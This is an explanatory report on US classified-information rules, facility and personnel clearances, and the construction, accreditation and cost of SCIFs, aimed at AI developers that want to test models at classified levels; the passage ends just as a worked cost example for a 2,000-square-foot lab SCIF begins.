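# Secure Facilities and Classified Computing at Private AI Developers

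## Classification levels and the approvals a company needs

In the United States, classified information is information that the federal government has formally decided to protect because its release would damage national security. Private firms hold a lot of it because the government buys aircraft, satellites and software from contractors, and federal rules govern how those firms must protect it. Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models) are new to this system. Agencies began placing commercial models on classified networks in 2024, and a presidential order in 2026 called for classified testing. A company that wants to take part needs the government's approval for itself, its staff, its rooms and its computers. Those approvals largely determine whether anyone could realistically test or train a frontier model at classified levels.

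### Levels and special categories

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out the three classification levels in use today. Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". At every level, the classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Officials who are unsure which of two levels applies must choose the lower one, and they must not classify the information at all if they have significant doubt about the need to do so.

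Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority can make an original decision to classify, so a company cannot declare its own research Secret. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for the government, or be under its control. A model a company built with its own money does not meet that condition, and neither does a test its staff ran on their own initiative, unless the government was involved in the work. Finally, the subject must fall within one of eight categories, including weapons of mass destruction, cryptology and infrastructure vulnerabilities.

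The order allows an agency to classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard for classification. The clause predates language models, but a model that assembles scattered chemistry papers into a working procedure produces roughly this kind of compilation. The order's ownership condition still applies to such compilations.

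Some information carries restrictions in addition to its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis, which people may handle only under access controls set by the Director of National Intelligence. A Secret document can be SCI, although people often speak of SCI as a level above Top Secret. A special access program applies similar restrictions to a particularly sensitive project, with tighter controls than its level alone would require.

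Unlike the other categories, Restricted Data rests on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The government does not need to own this information to classify it. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the Energy Department to classify nuclear information that a private party generated without a government contract. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must do so personally and in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. The government could therefore classify a nuclear bomb design that a company's own model produced on the company's own servers, but it might be unable to classify a chemical or cyber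 finding from the same servers.

### The four approvals

The main rulebook for companies is the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). It splits oversight among five agencies: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Defense Department carries out its oversight through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also serves other departments by agreement.

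| Approval | What it settles | Who grants it | What changes for SCI and Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Whether the company may have access to classified information, and up to what level | The overseeing agency, through DCSA for Pentagon contracts | The overseeing agency must also check eligibility for the category |
| Personnel clearance | Whether a given employee is eligible for access | The overseeing agency | The Director of National Intelligence controls access to SCI; the Energy Department and three other agencies grant access to the Restricted Data in their charge |
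| Approval of the space | Whether a particular room may hold classified material | DCSA, for ordinary Secret and Top Secret under Pentagon contracts | SCI needs a room accredited under the Director's rules |
| System authorization | Whether a particular computer system may process classified data | An authorizing official whom the overseeing agency appoints | Intelligence rules apply to SCI; the Energy Department's chief information officer sets the rules for Restricted Data |

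A facility clearance applies to a company rather than a building. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the conditions. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. It must not be under foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree that the agency finds inconsistent with the national interest, so a developer with large foreign investors should expect questions. It also needs a cleared senior manager with ultimate authority over the facility, a cleared facility security officer and a cleared official in charge of insider threats, though one employee may hold more than one of these posts. Other directors and major owners can sometimes stay uncleared if the agency agrees and the board formally excludes them from classified matters.

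A personnel clearance makes an employee eligible to see classified information. Before seeing any, the employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their task requires that particular information. Citizenship is a harder limit for AI research teams, many of which are international. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, only US citizens qualify for a clearance. Others can receive a limited access authorization, which goes no higher than Secret, covers a single program or project, and ends when that work does. A foreign researcher who designed half of a model's training process therefore could not work on that model in a Top Secret project.

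A computer needs its own approval, separate from those for its users and the room it is in. The *Information system security* provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations require the overseeing agency to authorize a company's system before the company uses it to process classified information. A cleared engineer in an approved room is still not allowed to open a Secret file on an unauthorized work laptop. The company must also appoint a cleared manager for the security of its classified systems. The manager must have enough technical skill for the systems' complexity, so a cluster of AI accelerators requires considerable expertise.

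### Closed areas and SCIFs

The space a company needs depends first on what it is storing. A folder of Secret papers can go into a government-approved safe, one of the options in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* section. Material that is too large or awkward to lock away at the end of the day, such as a server that runs all night, needs a secured room where classified items can stay out after the staff go home. Contractors have long called this room a "closed area", but its current official name is "open storage area".

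DCSA's *Facility Security Officer's Guide for Completing the Open Storage Approval Checklist* (2022) requires a company to explain why it needs an open storage room and to provide a prime contract number. The contract number alone is not enough justification. The room's classification level cannot exceed the company's facility clearance. A company may store Top Secret material in the room if someone responds to the alarm quickly. The Code of Federal Regulations allows 15 minutes if the surrounding site has layered security such as guards, fences and badge readers, and five minutes if it does not.

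A closed area is therefore enough for Secret work and for Top Secret work with no special category attached. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) needs a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which is a room, area or building that the government has accredited for storing, using, processing or discussing SCI. SCIFs must meet a stricter construction standard from 2010. Special access programs have their own accredited facilities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement to this rule* requires a company to accept the extra security measures before it can even negotiate over such work.

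The origin of classified information can matter more than its classification level in determining what kind of facility an AI developer needs. A test built from Secret intercepted communications could need a SCIF, while one built from Top Secret military engineering data might run in a closed area.

### No approval without a sponsor

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency that needs the work, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, must sponsor the company. The rule is meant to tie every clearance to a government requirement. When the need ends, the overseeing agency may end the clearance.

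Money and preparation therefore do not help a developer much if it has no classified contract. Even if it hired a former intelligence security chief and built a room to the exact federal standard, it could not store any Secret documents there.

Sponsorship can start while a company is still bidding, if it needs classified access to bid. "Contract" here includes licenses, grants and other agreements, so a research agreement with a federal laboratory could be enough. A developer could also qualify as a subcontractor to a cleared cloud provider or defense firm. An agency can also request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance, if it describes a compelling need and formally accepts the risk. This seems well suited to a one-off model test.

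Agencies can also work outside the industrial system, because the operating manual leaves intact their power to grant individuals access to classified information. An agency could brief researchers from an uncleared company if it found them eligible. The company still could not keep notes of the briefing, and the researchers would have to read and discuss the material on government premises or at another approved site.

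### Four kinds of AI work

"Running AI on classified systems" can mean very different things, which place different demands on a secure site. The first difference concerns a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model.

Training produces a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text and other data. For a frontier model, this takes tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, running for weeks or months. To train one at a classified level, a company would need approval for a facility the size of a data center, as well as cleared staff to keep it running.

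Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to teach it a subject or change its behavior. It usually needs a small fraction of the hardware used for the original training. Inference is the everyday use of a model, in which someone enters a prompt and the model computes an answer without changing its weights. One copy of a large model can run on anything from a single server to a few racks, which a well-equipped closed area can support.

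Evaluation is a form of inference in which testers give the model a set of questions or tasks and score the results. They sometimes also give it software tools or a mock network to attack. Evaluation needs little computing compared with training. Staffing is harder, because someone who understands the model has to work with someone who understands the weapon or the network, and both need clearances and a room they are both allowed to enter.

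These kinds of work also differ in where classified information ends up. In inference and evaluation, it appears in prompts and answers, and if the operators keep no record of it in the systems around the model, the weights are no more secret than before. Training and fine-tuning on classified data can put that information into the weights, since models can memorize passages and repeat them later. The Energy Department's nuclear rules treat as classified anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. Weights that can be prompted to reproduce a secret would seem to fit that description. A careful agency would probably hold such a model at the level of its most sensitive training data, and the developer could not then put it back into a public product.

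### A worked example

Suppose a developer with no classified work tests a new model for a government agency, using unclassified questions about chemical weapons that the agency supplied. The model gives a usable answer about the step that the agency's chemists consider hardest. Because the developer did the testing for the government, the agency has grounds to classify the result, and it classifies it as Secret.

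Those grounds would be much weaker if the developer had written the questions and run the test for itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* section is even stricter for companies that already hold a clearance. Information they originate outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it also incorporates classified information to which they had earlier access. A cleared company that thinks it has found something dangerous must still protect the finding as if it were classified, mark it as awaiting a decision and send it to the interested agency. Obama's order gives that agency 30 days to decide. Even if the model's answer stays unclassified, the agency could classify a government chemist's confirmation that the recipe works, because that confirmation is government information.

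The developer in the example now holds a Secret finding and has no approvals. It first needs a facility clearance, and the agency that classified the result is the obvious sponsor. The company names its security officials, submits them for investigation and discloses its foreign ties. Until the decision comes, neither the company nor its employees may access classified information, including the result those employees discovered. The classifying agency can ease this problem by taking custody of the results and granting a few named researchers access directly. The overseeing agency may also issue an interim facility clearance at its sole discretion.

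Staff get their clearances next, or at the same time. A tester who isn't a US citizen and read the model's answer the day it appeared might get a limited authorization, because the finding is only Secret. If it were Top Secret, the tester would have to leave the project.

The company can keep a printed report in an approved safe once the agency has confirmed that the company can protect it. Discussing the finding is harder because staff may not do so on ordinary phones, in public places or in any other way that outsiders could intercept. The team needs a controlled room instead of the usual video call. To leave a computer holding the results on overnight, the company needs a closed area. If the chemists had recognized the hard step from intelligence about a foreign weapons program, the finding might be SCI, in which case the developer would need access to a SCIF.

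The company also needs approval for its computers. The model's answer is probably stored in evaluation logs, chat threads and backups that aren't authorized for Secret data, and the company will have to work with the agency to remove it. One authorized standalone machine is enough for writing up the finding, but to test whether the model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question, the developer must bring the weights into an approved room and run inference there on authorized servers.

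Fixing the fault is even harder. The direct method is to fine-tune the model on the classified exchange until it refuses to answer, but the company wants to release the model's weights to the public, and they would then have been trained on Secret material. A more workable method would be for the agency to write an unclassified description of what the model should refuse, which the developer could use for training on its ordinary systems. The order already directs agencies to prepare versions of their documents at the lowest classification possible, or unclassified, when only a small part is classified.

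## How a SCIF is built and accredited under ICD 705

If the finding in that example turned out to be SCI, the developer would need a SCIF. Security staff call the rules for building one "ICD 705", after Intelligence Community Directive 705, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in May 2010. The directive is three pages long and has no construction details. Two standards followed that September, ICS 705-1 on physical and technical requirements and ICS 705-2 on accrediting and sharing SCIFs. Builders work mainly from a much longer Technical Specification, which contains the wall drawings, alarm rules and forms.

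### Before 2010

The directive, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), replaced Director of Central Intelligence Directive (DCID) 6/9, whose name dates from the years when the head of the CIA also oversaw the other intelligence agencies. By 2010 DCID 6/9 had a manual, several annexes and three amending memoranda. One of the memoranda, ODNI (2005), rewrote the rules for bringing portable electronic devices into a SCIF. Special access programs had their own Pentagon manual, Joint Air Force, Army and Navy (JAFAN) 6/9.

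When more than one set of rules was in use, a room that satisfied one customer might not satisfy the next, and a contractor could have to build a second one. ODNI wanted any intelligence agency to be able to use any SCIF, so it set uniform requirements for all SCIFs. Special access facilities have moved toward the same standard. Since 2017, an official can also accredit a special access facility as a SCIF after finding its construction records complete and free of waivers.

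When the standards changed in 2010, agencies could keep running existing SCIFs under the standards that applied at their last accreditation. They had to meet the new standards only when a SCIF came up for re-accreditation. This is probably one reason ODNI was still trying to bring SCIFs up to the current standard 15 years later.

### From first request to accreditation letter

The head of an intelligence agency can accredit SCIFs or delegate that power to one named accrediting official. For many Pentagon contractors, this official works at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

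The process starts with concept approval. The sponsor explains why the contract needs a SCIF, and the company describes how many people will use the room, whether they will discuss SCI or only read it, which computers they need and whether material will stay out overnight. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (version 1.4, 2017) advises companies to coordinate their security plans with the accrediting official before anyone designs the room, orders materials or signs contracts. A developer that builds the room before consulting the official may have to take down walls and rebuild them.

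A site security manager is responsible for the project's security. The manager and the accrediting official assess who might want the information at that site, how they could get it, how likely they are to try and how much harm they would do. They also find out who occupies the rest of the building and the buildings next door. A nearby diplomatic mission can require extra countermeasures if it belongs to a country with strong technical spying capabilities. This could matter in San Francisco, where several AI developers have offices and China has a consulate. The government's threat lists are themselves classified, and a document that links a threat level to a SCIF's location normally takes the same classification. A company with no approved space may therefore be unable to store part of the risk assessment for its own planned SCIF.

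The site security manager then writes a construction security plan, which the accrediting official must approve. It covers who may work on the site, how the company will control access, where materials come from and who may see the drawings. Without these controls, a worker could hide a microphone in an open wall, and the locks the company installs later would not protect against it. Builders in the United States must generally use "US persons", which includes permanent residents as well as citizens.

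ODNI has considered restricting the work to citizens. Someone asked about this in March 2026 at a public meeting of the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials and contractors discuss industrial security. The ODNI representative did not know of the idea, but an industry member remembered another ODNI official raising it a year earlier (transcript, NISPPAC 2026). Nobody at the meeting could say whether ODNI was still considering it.

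The company also submits its drawings with a pre-construction checklist, in effect an early draft of the form that will describe the finished room. The checklist lets the accrediting official catch mistakes, such as a badly placed door, before the company builds them.

The next step is the TEMPEST review. Working computers give off faint electromagnetic signals, which cables and metal pipes can carry out of a room. A skilled attacker with the right receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from them. TEMPEST is the government's name for the standards and countermeasures against such leaks. A Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, a specially qualified government employee, studies the plans and recommends countermeasures. These may be as simple as moving equipment away from an outside wall, or may include filters on the power lines and metal foil in the walls. ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation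 and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), or ICS 705-2, requires every accreditation to include this review and a check that the countermeasures are in place. The review is best done early, because foil costs much less to install in an open wall than in a finished one.

Agencies handle TEMPEST testing differently. According to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025), CIA officials told contractors that the agency did not require them to pay for or run their own tests. It would accept an untested room if the company had built it to CIA standards.

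During construction, the site security manager inspects the work and reports any departure from the plan. Photographs help because the wallboard later hides the studs and foil. For a sensitive site, the accrediting official can also require construction surveillance technicians, who watch the workers and screen what comes in.

When the room is finished, the company completes the Fixed Facility Checklist, a 21-page form that covers the building and its surroundings, the perimeter, doors, alarms, telephones, soundproofing, computers and the means of destroying classified material. The accrediting official or a deputy then inspects the room and reviews the checklist, operating procedures, emergency plan, construction security plan and any waiver requests. The official may also order a sweep for hidden listening devices.

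If the room passes, the company receives a letter of accreditation. The letter identifies the SCIF, gives the date accreditation takes effect and states that the room meets the standards. It also specifies the storage type, whether people may discuss SCI in the room, whether they may use amplified sound, and any waivers. A company therefore cannot turn a reading room into a video-conference room simply by adding a screen. The letter does not cover the computers inside, which need their own system authorization.

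### The threats behind the construction rules

A SCIF's perimeter is a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling. The walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, continuing below any raised floor and above any suspended ceiling, both of which are common in data halls. In an ordinary office, partitions often stop at the suspended ceiling, so an intruder can lift a tile and climb over. Builders must also finish and paint the full height of SCIF walls so that an inspector can see whether anyone has cut into them.

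The standard SCIF wall consists of metal studs 16 inches apart, several layers of wallboard and sound-absorbing insulation. If SCI will be left out overnight and the site has little other protection, the builders add expanded metal mesh or a layer of plywood, glued and screwed in place. A burglar with a saw would take longer to cut through the reinforced wall and would leave obvious damage. Since 2012 the Technical Specification has called its wall drawings "suggested", so a company can use a different design if the accrediting official agrees that it gives equal protection.

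Soundproofing protects against someone listening from the corridor or the office next door. The usual measure is the sound transmission class, a laboratory rating of how much a partition reduces noise. A SCIF in which people discuss classified matters normally needs a rating of at least 45, at which a listener outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers or video conferencing need at least 50. A weak door or an unsealed gap can let sound through even when the wall is good, so the doors need seals as well. In some rooms, small speakers at the perimeter also play masking noise.

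During the day, only people with access may enter through the main door, usually by badge and code. The last person to leave must lock it with a high-security combination lock that meets a federal specification. The accrediting official can accept alternatives to many construction details, but cannot accept an untested lock in place of this one, because the government chose this lock for its tested properties. Emergency exits have no outside handle and set off an alarm when opened.

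Every duct, pipe and cable that crosses the perimeter is a possible route in or out. A duct opening larger than 96 square inches, slightly more than a sheet of letter paper, generally needs steel bars or a similar barrier to keep a person from crawling through. Even a small duct can carry voices, so it may need baffles. Builders try to bring cables in at as few points as possible and seal the gaps around them. Metal pipes and wires can also conduct signals, so the TEMPEST specialist may ask for a non-conducting section in a pipe or fiber-optic cable instead of copper.

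These rules are much harder for an AI developer to meet than for a firm that needs a conference room. A few racks of AI accelerators can produce as much heat as the electric heaters in dozens of homes. Air cooling requires large ducts, which need bars and baffles that obstruct the flow. Liquid cooling avoids these large openings but requires more metal pipes through the wall. The racks also need much more power than an office, so any filters on the supply must be larger. All of this is feasible, but the cooling and power designs belong in the first drawings the accrediting official sees.

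When a SCIF is empty, alarms protect it, using motion sensors inside and special switches that detect a door opening. The rules also set response times, because an alarm is useful only if someone arrives before the intruder has finished. If SCI stays out overnight, the limit is 15 minutes for a SCIF with "security in depth" and five minutes for one without it, the same as for Top Secret material in a closed area. Security in depth means outer layers of protection likely to detect an intruder before they reach the SCIF. One layer can be enough if the accrediting official accepts it, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate or a building with its own access controls and alarms. Most large data-center campuses already have fences and guards, but a downtown office that shares its lobby with other tenants may have trouble qualifying.

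Radio-frequency shielding is the requirement that outside accounts most often overstate. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, a guide for the Security Industry Association, describes a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio signals. Some SCIFs are built this way, but others rely on distance from the outside wall, on the surrounding site or on the equipment itself, depending on what the TEMPEST review found. Shielding blocks both emissions from the computers and signals from a transmitter that someone has hidden in the room or carried in. Strict limits on phones and smartwatches also help guard against transmitters, and AI engineers used to working with a personal laptop and a phone on the desk would notice these limits every day.

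### Storage types and the server hall

The accreditation letter names the SCIF's type, which depends mostly on what happens to SCI when people leave.

| Type | Where the SCI goes when people leave | Alarm response | Suitable AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed storage | Into approved safes | 15 minutes | Reading test reports; short tests on a machine with removable drives |
| Open storage | It may stay out | 15 minutes with security in depth, 5 without | Servers that run overnight with nobody present |
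| Continuous operation | Someone is always there | Depends on how the room stores SCI | A server hall with staff on site around the clock |
| Secure working area | Out of the room, which may not store SCI | 15 minutes | Meetings and briefings |

A server hall that runs unattended needs open storage, just as a server left on overnight for ordinary Secret work needs a closed area. Closed storage could work for a small evaluation if staff shut the machine down and locked up the drives each evening, but a three-day test would have to stop and restart. Continuous operation would let the test run without interruption, but it requires cleared staff on every shift.

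An "open storage SCIF" is a SCIF with permission to leave SCI out. An "open storage area", despite the similar name, is a closed area and not a SCIF. In January 2026, DCSA began letting contractors that follow its procedures approve their own open storage areas, but SCIFs still need approval from the government's accrediting official.

A developer could also put its servers and analysts in separate rooms. It could seek accreditation for open storage in the server hall but not for SCI discussions, since fan noise makes the hall a poor place to meet. The analysts could then work in an adjoining room with adequate soundproofing. To allow discussions in the server hall later, the company would have to improve the hall and get its accreditation changed.

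Inside a SCIF, a compartmented area keeps one program's information away from people who have access to SCI but not to that program. It might be a separate room or a partitioned desk with a screen that others cannot see. During model testing, a chemist with access to intelligence about a foreign weapons program could score the model's answers in the compartmented area while the engineers who maintain the servers stay outside. The accrediting official approves the arrangement, and the larger SCIF's TEMPEST rules also apply inside the area.

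Temporary SCIFs, sometimes in tents or vehicles, serve tactical, emergency or other immediate needs under lighter rules. They are a poor basis for a lasting research program. A mobile SCIF, however, can be meant for long use even though it is on wheels. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*, reported that the Pentagon plans to produce about 50 of them under an initiative called the Secure Space Network. A developer might use one to read and discuss classified results, though it would probably not have the power or cooling for a large model. The accrediting official has to check prefabricated rooms like any others, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that a manufacturer's promise of accreditation without modification may not be accurate.

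### Waivers and sharing

Older buildings often cannot meet every requirement as written. The accrediting official can approve a mitigation, which is another way to provide the same level of protection. For example, if a beam prevents construction of the standard wall, a thicker layer of another material might be acceptable. The official records the decision, and the room still counts as meeting the standard.

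A waiver is for a room that does not meet the standard. The accrediting official must request it in writing and explain the mission need and the exact shortfall. Only the head of the intelligence agency, or one senior official the head has chosen, can grant it, and the chosen official cannot be the accrediting official who requested it. The agency must report the waiver to ODNI within 30 days.

An agency also needs a waiver to require more than the standard. This protects the purpose of the 2010 reform. If every agency could add a little extra security, each would soon have its own standard again and might refuse to accept the others' rooms.

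ICS 705-2 requires every intelligence agency to accept another agency's accreditation of a SCIF that has no waivers, a rule called reciprocity. When a second agency wants to use a SCIF regularly, the two agencies' security authorities sign a co-use agreement that divides their responsibilities. The original host normally stays in charge. If the second agency needs changes, such as open storage in a closed-storage room, it normally pays for them. It can move in before the paperwork is complete if both authorities consent.

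A SCIF may hold another organization's SCI for up to seven days without a co-use agreement, and its security officer may lend a conference room for an occasional discussion, provided that the security authority is told within 10 days. An AI developer without a SCIF could therefore have its cleared researchers discuss a model's results in a contractor's SCIF one afternoon and store the classified test questions there for the week. Running the model there would be harder, because the host would need a computer authorized for both the data and the software.

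Industry representatives say that reciprocity works less well in practice. Kathy Andrews of Northrop Grumman, who chaired the industry group on physical security, complained that there was no government-wide policy for carrying out ICD 705 and its TEMPEST rules (NISPPAC 2024). At NISPPAC's March 2026 meeting, her colleague Christopher Stolkey described inconsistent reciprocity and said that customers interpreted the requirements differently. Spangler and Adler, in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, likewise found "significant shortfalls" in how agencies apply the directive's goals. Contractors have a reason to complain because they pay for extra requirements, but the CIA's separate position on testing fits their account. A developer that expects to work for two agencies would be wise to ask both about TEMPEST before it builds.

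### Keeping and losing an accreditation

The accreditation letter has no fixed expiry date, but the agency's security authority must re-evaluate the SCIF periodically. How often depends on the sensitivity of the work, the threat, changes to the facility and its security record. Major modifications, changes in the threat and changes in the sensitivity of the programs inside all require re-accreditation under the current standards. This could be awkward for AI companies, which replace their hardware every few years. Replacing a server should not count as a major modification, but doubling the power supply and cutting new cooling lines through the wall might well count as one.

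When a SCIF is no longer needed, the company must remove all SCI and any visible sign of what the mission involved. In a server hall, this includes everything on the drives. The accrediting official then withdraws the accreditation and reports the withdrawal to ODNI's central register. Contractors told NISPPAC in 2025 that they lacked procedures for cleaning solid-state drives after classified data had reached the wrong system, and that such an accident could cost millions of dollars. By March 2026 the Energy Department had finished procedures for several kinds of contamination, but industry representatives said that the Pentagon's work had stalled.

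If a company loses its contract but keeps the empty room under control at the Secret level for less than a year, the accrediting official may re-accredit the room once under the standards that originally applied, after a new inspection and an updated set of documents. This could help a developer whose government testing is intermittent, if it finds its next sponsor in time.

### The version in force in late 2026

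As of December 2026, the governing documents appear to be the 2010 directive, its two standards and version 1.5.1 of the Technical Specification, which dates from 2021. A later technical amendment to the directive, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, reflected a reorganization that made the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center responsible for security functions. The amendment did not change construction requirements.

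*Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, says that ODNI overhauled ICD 705 earlier that year. According to the alert, the new rules required radio-frequency shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, along with new TEMPEST countermeasures, and many existing SCIFs would need to be completely rebuilt.

Government records suggest otherwise. In May 2025, ODNI officials told NISPPAC that they were looking to upgrade the whole 705 series and planned to revise all 14 chapters of the Technical Specification. According to the minutes of the March 2026 meeting (NISPPAC, 2026), industry still expected the new ICS 705-1 in the first quarter. It apparently was not issued by then either. In June 2026, *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (Cushman & Wakefield, 2026), from a property broker that helps contractors find secure space, described version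 1.5.1 as still in effect and the revision as forthcoming. No later version seems to have become public since.

According to Fisher, a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs and special access facilities in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. This effectively ended the long exemption for older rooms. Contractors had to prepare compliance plans, and many spent 2025 deciding which rooms were worth upgrading. The Holland & Knight alert mentions the same plans, so its reference to a new edition of the standard may be a misreading of the compliance order, or may come from a draft.

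That deadline has weakened since the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans on May 4, 2026. Cushman & Wakefield interprets the withdrawal as ending the single government-wide timetable and leaving individual programs and sponsors to set their own expectations. Fisher's guide, published two months later, still gives the end of 2028 and does not mention the withdrawal. The Cushman & Wakefield account reflects the more recent policy, but the broker advises contractors not to wait and earns money when they build.

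The main dispute over the coming revision concerns TEMPEST. The government has been developing a tool to rate the risk at each site, and Stolkey told the March meeting that it tended to rate everything as high risk. Contractors would then have to tear out and rebuild walls, often with nowhere else to put their staff during the work. He doubted that this was the best use of security money and suspected that most security chiefs would spend an extra million dollars on insider threats, cyberattacks or supply chains first. Officials argue that foreign services have become much better at intercepting signals since 2010. Congress does not know the total cost, and *Senate Report 119-51* describes a proposed requirement that the Director of National Intelligence estimate what the federal government would spend to bring the intelligence agencies' SCIFs into compliance.

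Shielding is the greatest uncertainty for a developer planning its first SCIF. A room built to version 1.5.1 can be accredited today but may need expensive work after the revision. Adding heavy shielding before it is required could save money later, but exceeding the standard requires a waiver, and other agencies may not automatically accept a room that has one. The company would therefore need the accrediting official and the TEMPEST specialist to agree on the shielding before construction starts.

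## What SCIFs cost and how long they take

Most published prices for ordinary SCIFs come from firms that build them or advise on them. *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), an article in the site-selection trade magazine Area Development, gives an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. In May 2026 the advisory firm Plante Moran put large SCIFs at around $500 and said that small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. Adamo Security, a SCIF builder, reported in 2024 that fitting one out in an existing building typically cost $600 to $750 per square foot. For rooms under 200 square feet, Adamo advised budgeting at least $900 and had seen prices as high as $1,800. At 8,000 square feet the price could fall below $300.

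None of these firms publishes the projects behind its averages. They may also be pricing different things, since a room that can use the building's existing power and ventilation costs much less than one that cannot. Builders have a reason to quote prices that bring in customers, so government budgets are a useful check on their figures.

### Government figures

The National Security Agency's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) prices a 760,000-square-foot operations building at Fort Meade, Maryland, at $751 per square foot. The agency plans to build all of it to SCIF standards. With the budget's standard allowances for contingencies and supervision, the figure is about $840 per square foot. Another $193.5 million for furniture, security systems and computer equipment comes from other accounts.

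The NSA is paying more than the building's size alone would suggest because the price also covers foundations, elevators, redundant power, and the delays of building on a secure site where workers need escorts. A company fitting out part of an office it already leases avoids most of these costs.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) separates the extra cost of a SCIF from the cost of the building around it. A planner takes the price of ordinary office space, $252 per square foot in the Corps' example, and multiplies it by factors for size, threat and shielding. For a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the United States with no shielding, the extra construction costs $202 per square foot, and security oversight of the builders adds $227. If the TEMPEST review requires shielding, the extra construction cost rises to $379. The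 guidance expired in 2014 and its prices are out of date, but its proportions suggest that a quote for construction alone could leave out a large expense.

The Pentagon's current unit costs are harder to apply. The figures in the *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) include conduits for an intrusion detection system but exclude its installation, as well as design and supervision. Using the guide's office building price for a SCIF would leave out much of what makes the room a SCIF.

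### Fixed costs and floor area

Some costs barely change with the size of the room. Every SCIF needs a sound-rated door with a high-security lock, an intrusion detection system, an access control system, a design and a project manager. So Adamo warns that cutting a plan from 600 square feet to 300 will not halve the price. Strategic Solutions Unlimited, another company in the business, makes the same point about cutting 1,800 square feet to 900.

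Suppose these fixed items cost $150,000 and everything else costs $500 per square foot. A 200-square-foot room then costs $250,000, or $1,250 per square foot. A 2,000-square-foot room costs $1.15 million, or $575 per square foot. Beyond that size the savings are small, and an 8,000-square-foot room still costs about $519 per square foot.

Larger rooms also need less wall per square foot of floor, which lowers their cost per square foot because much of the special construction is in the walls. A room measuring 10 by 20 feet has 60 feet of wall around 200 square feet of floor. One measuring 40 by 50 feet has ten times the floor area but only three times the wall.

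Costs that grow with the room include wallboard, insulation, wiring, ventilation and any shielding. These costs depend heavily on design. According to Adamo, using the higher soundproofing rating for interior walls and doors where the lower one would do can add more than 15 percent to the cost of the whole project. A room in the middle of a building costs less than one with windows or outside walls. If the sponsor or accrediting official requires US citizens instead of US persons, fewer firms can bid, which tends to raise the price and lengthen the schedule.

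### Where the time goes

The schedule depends first on a sponsor, and extra spending does little to speed up this stage. The agency or prime contractor issues a DD-254, the form that sets out a contract's security requirements, and the government assigns an accrediting official.

Design comes next, and a developer can hire more architects to speed it up, but the official cannot approve the design until it reflects the risk assessment. Adamo Security calls starting construction before that approval "build on risk", because the government has no obligation to accredit the result even if it meets the standard. A rich AI company could afford to lose the money spent on construction, but it would still have trouble proving that nobody had tampered with the walls, since no official would have approved the security plan for the work.

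Procurement is the step companies most easily underestimate. According to Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF*, sound-rated doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive. The company's *Secure Facilities and SCIFs* estimates that managing these orders poorly can delay a project by 20 to 30 weeks. Ordering early is the best remedy, but the developer must then guess what the TEMPEST review will require. Guessing is riskier for a room full of AI servers, which needs larger filters.

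Construction is the stage that extra money can shorten most, by paying for overtime and extra shifts. Using an existing building saves even more time. Bryan says that design, permits and construction take 18 to 24 months for a new building, but that it has sometimes finished all three in four to six months in an existing one.

After construction, the developer waits for inspection and accreditation. Bryan reports that reviews by the Defense Intelligence Agency can take up to seven months and that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, is often faster. Failing an inspection can add a few weeks to several months.

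Published totals differ widely, partly because firms use "accreditation" to mean different things. Plante Moran allows six to 18 months for accreditation, on top of planning and construction, and Area Development gives 12 to 18. Adamo, by contrast, says that even the smallest projects rarely take less than six months from bidding to move-in. Plante Moran's steps include design reviews, which must happen before construction starts, so adding its full 18 months to a construction schedule probably double-counts some of the time. Area Development warned that the pending ICD 705 revision could double the wait for accreditation to 24 to 36 months.

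### A 2,000-square-foot SCIF at an AI lab

Suppose an AI lab wants to turn 2,000 square feet of its office into a SCIF with desks, a meeting room and a small server room. The lab already has a facility clearance and a sponsor.

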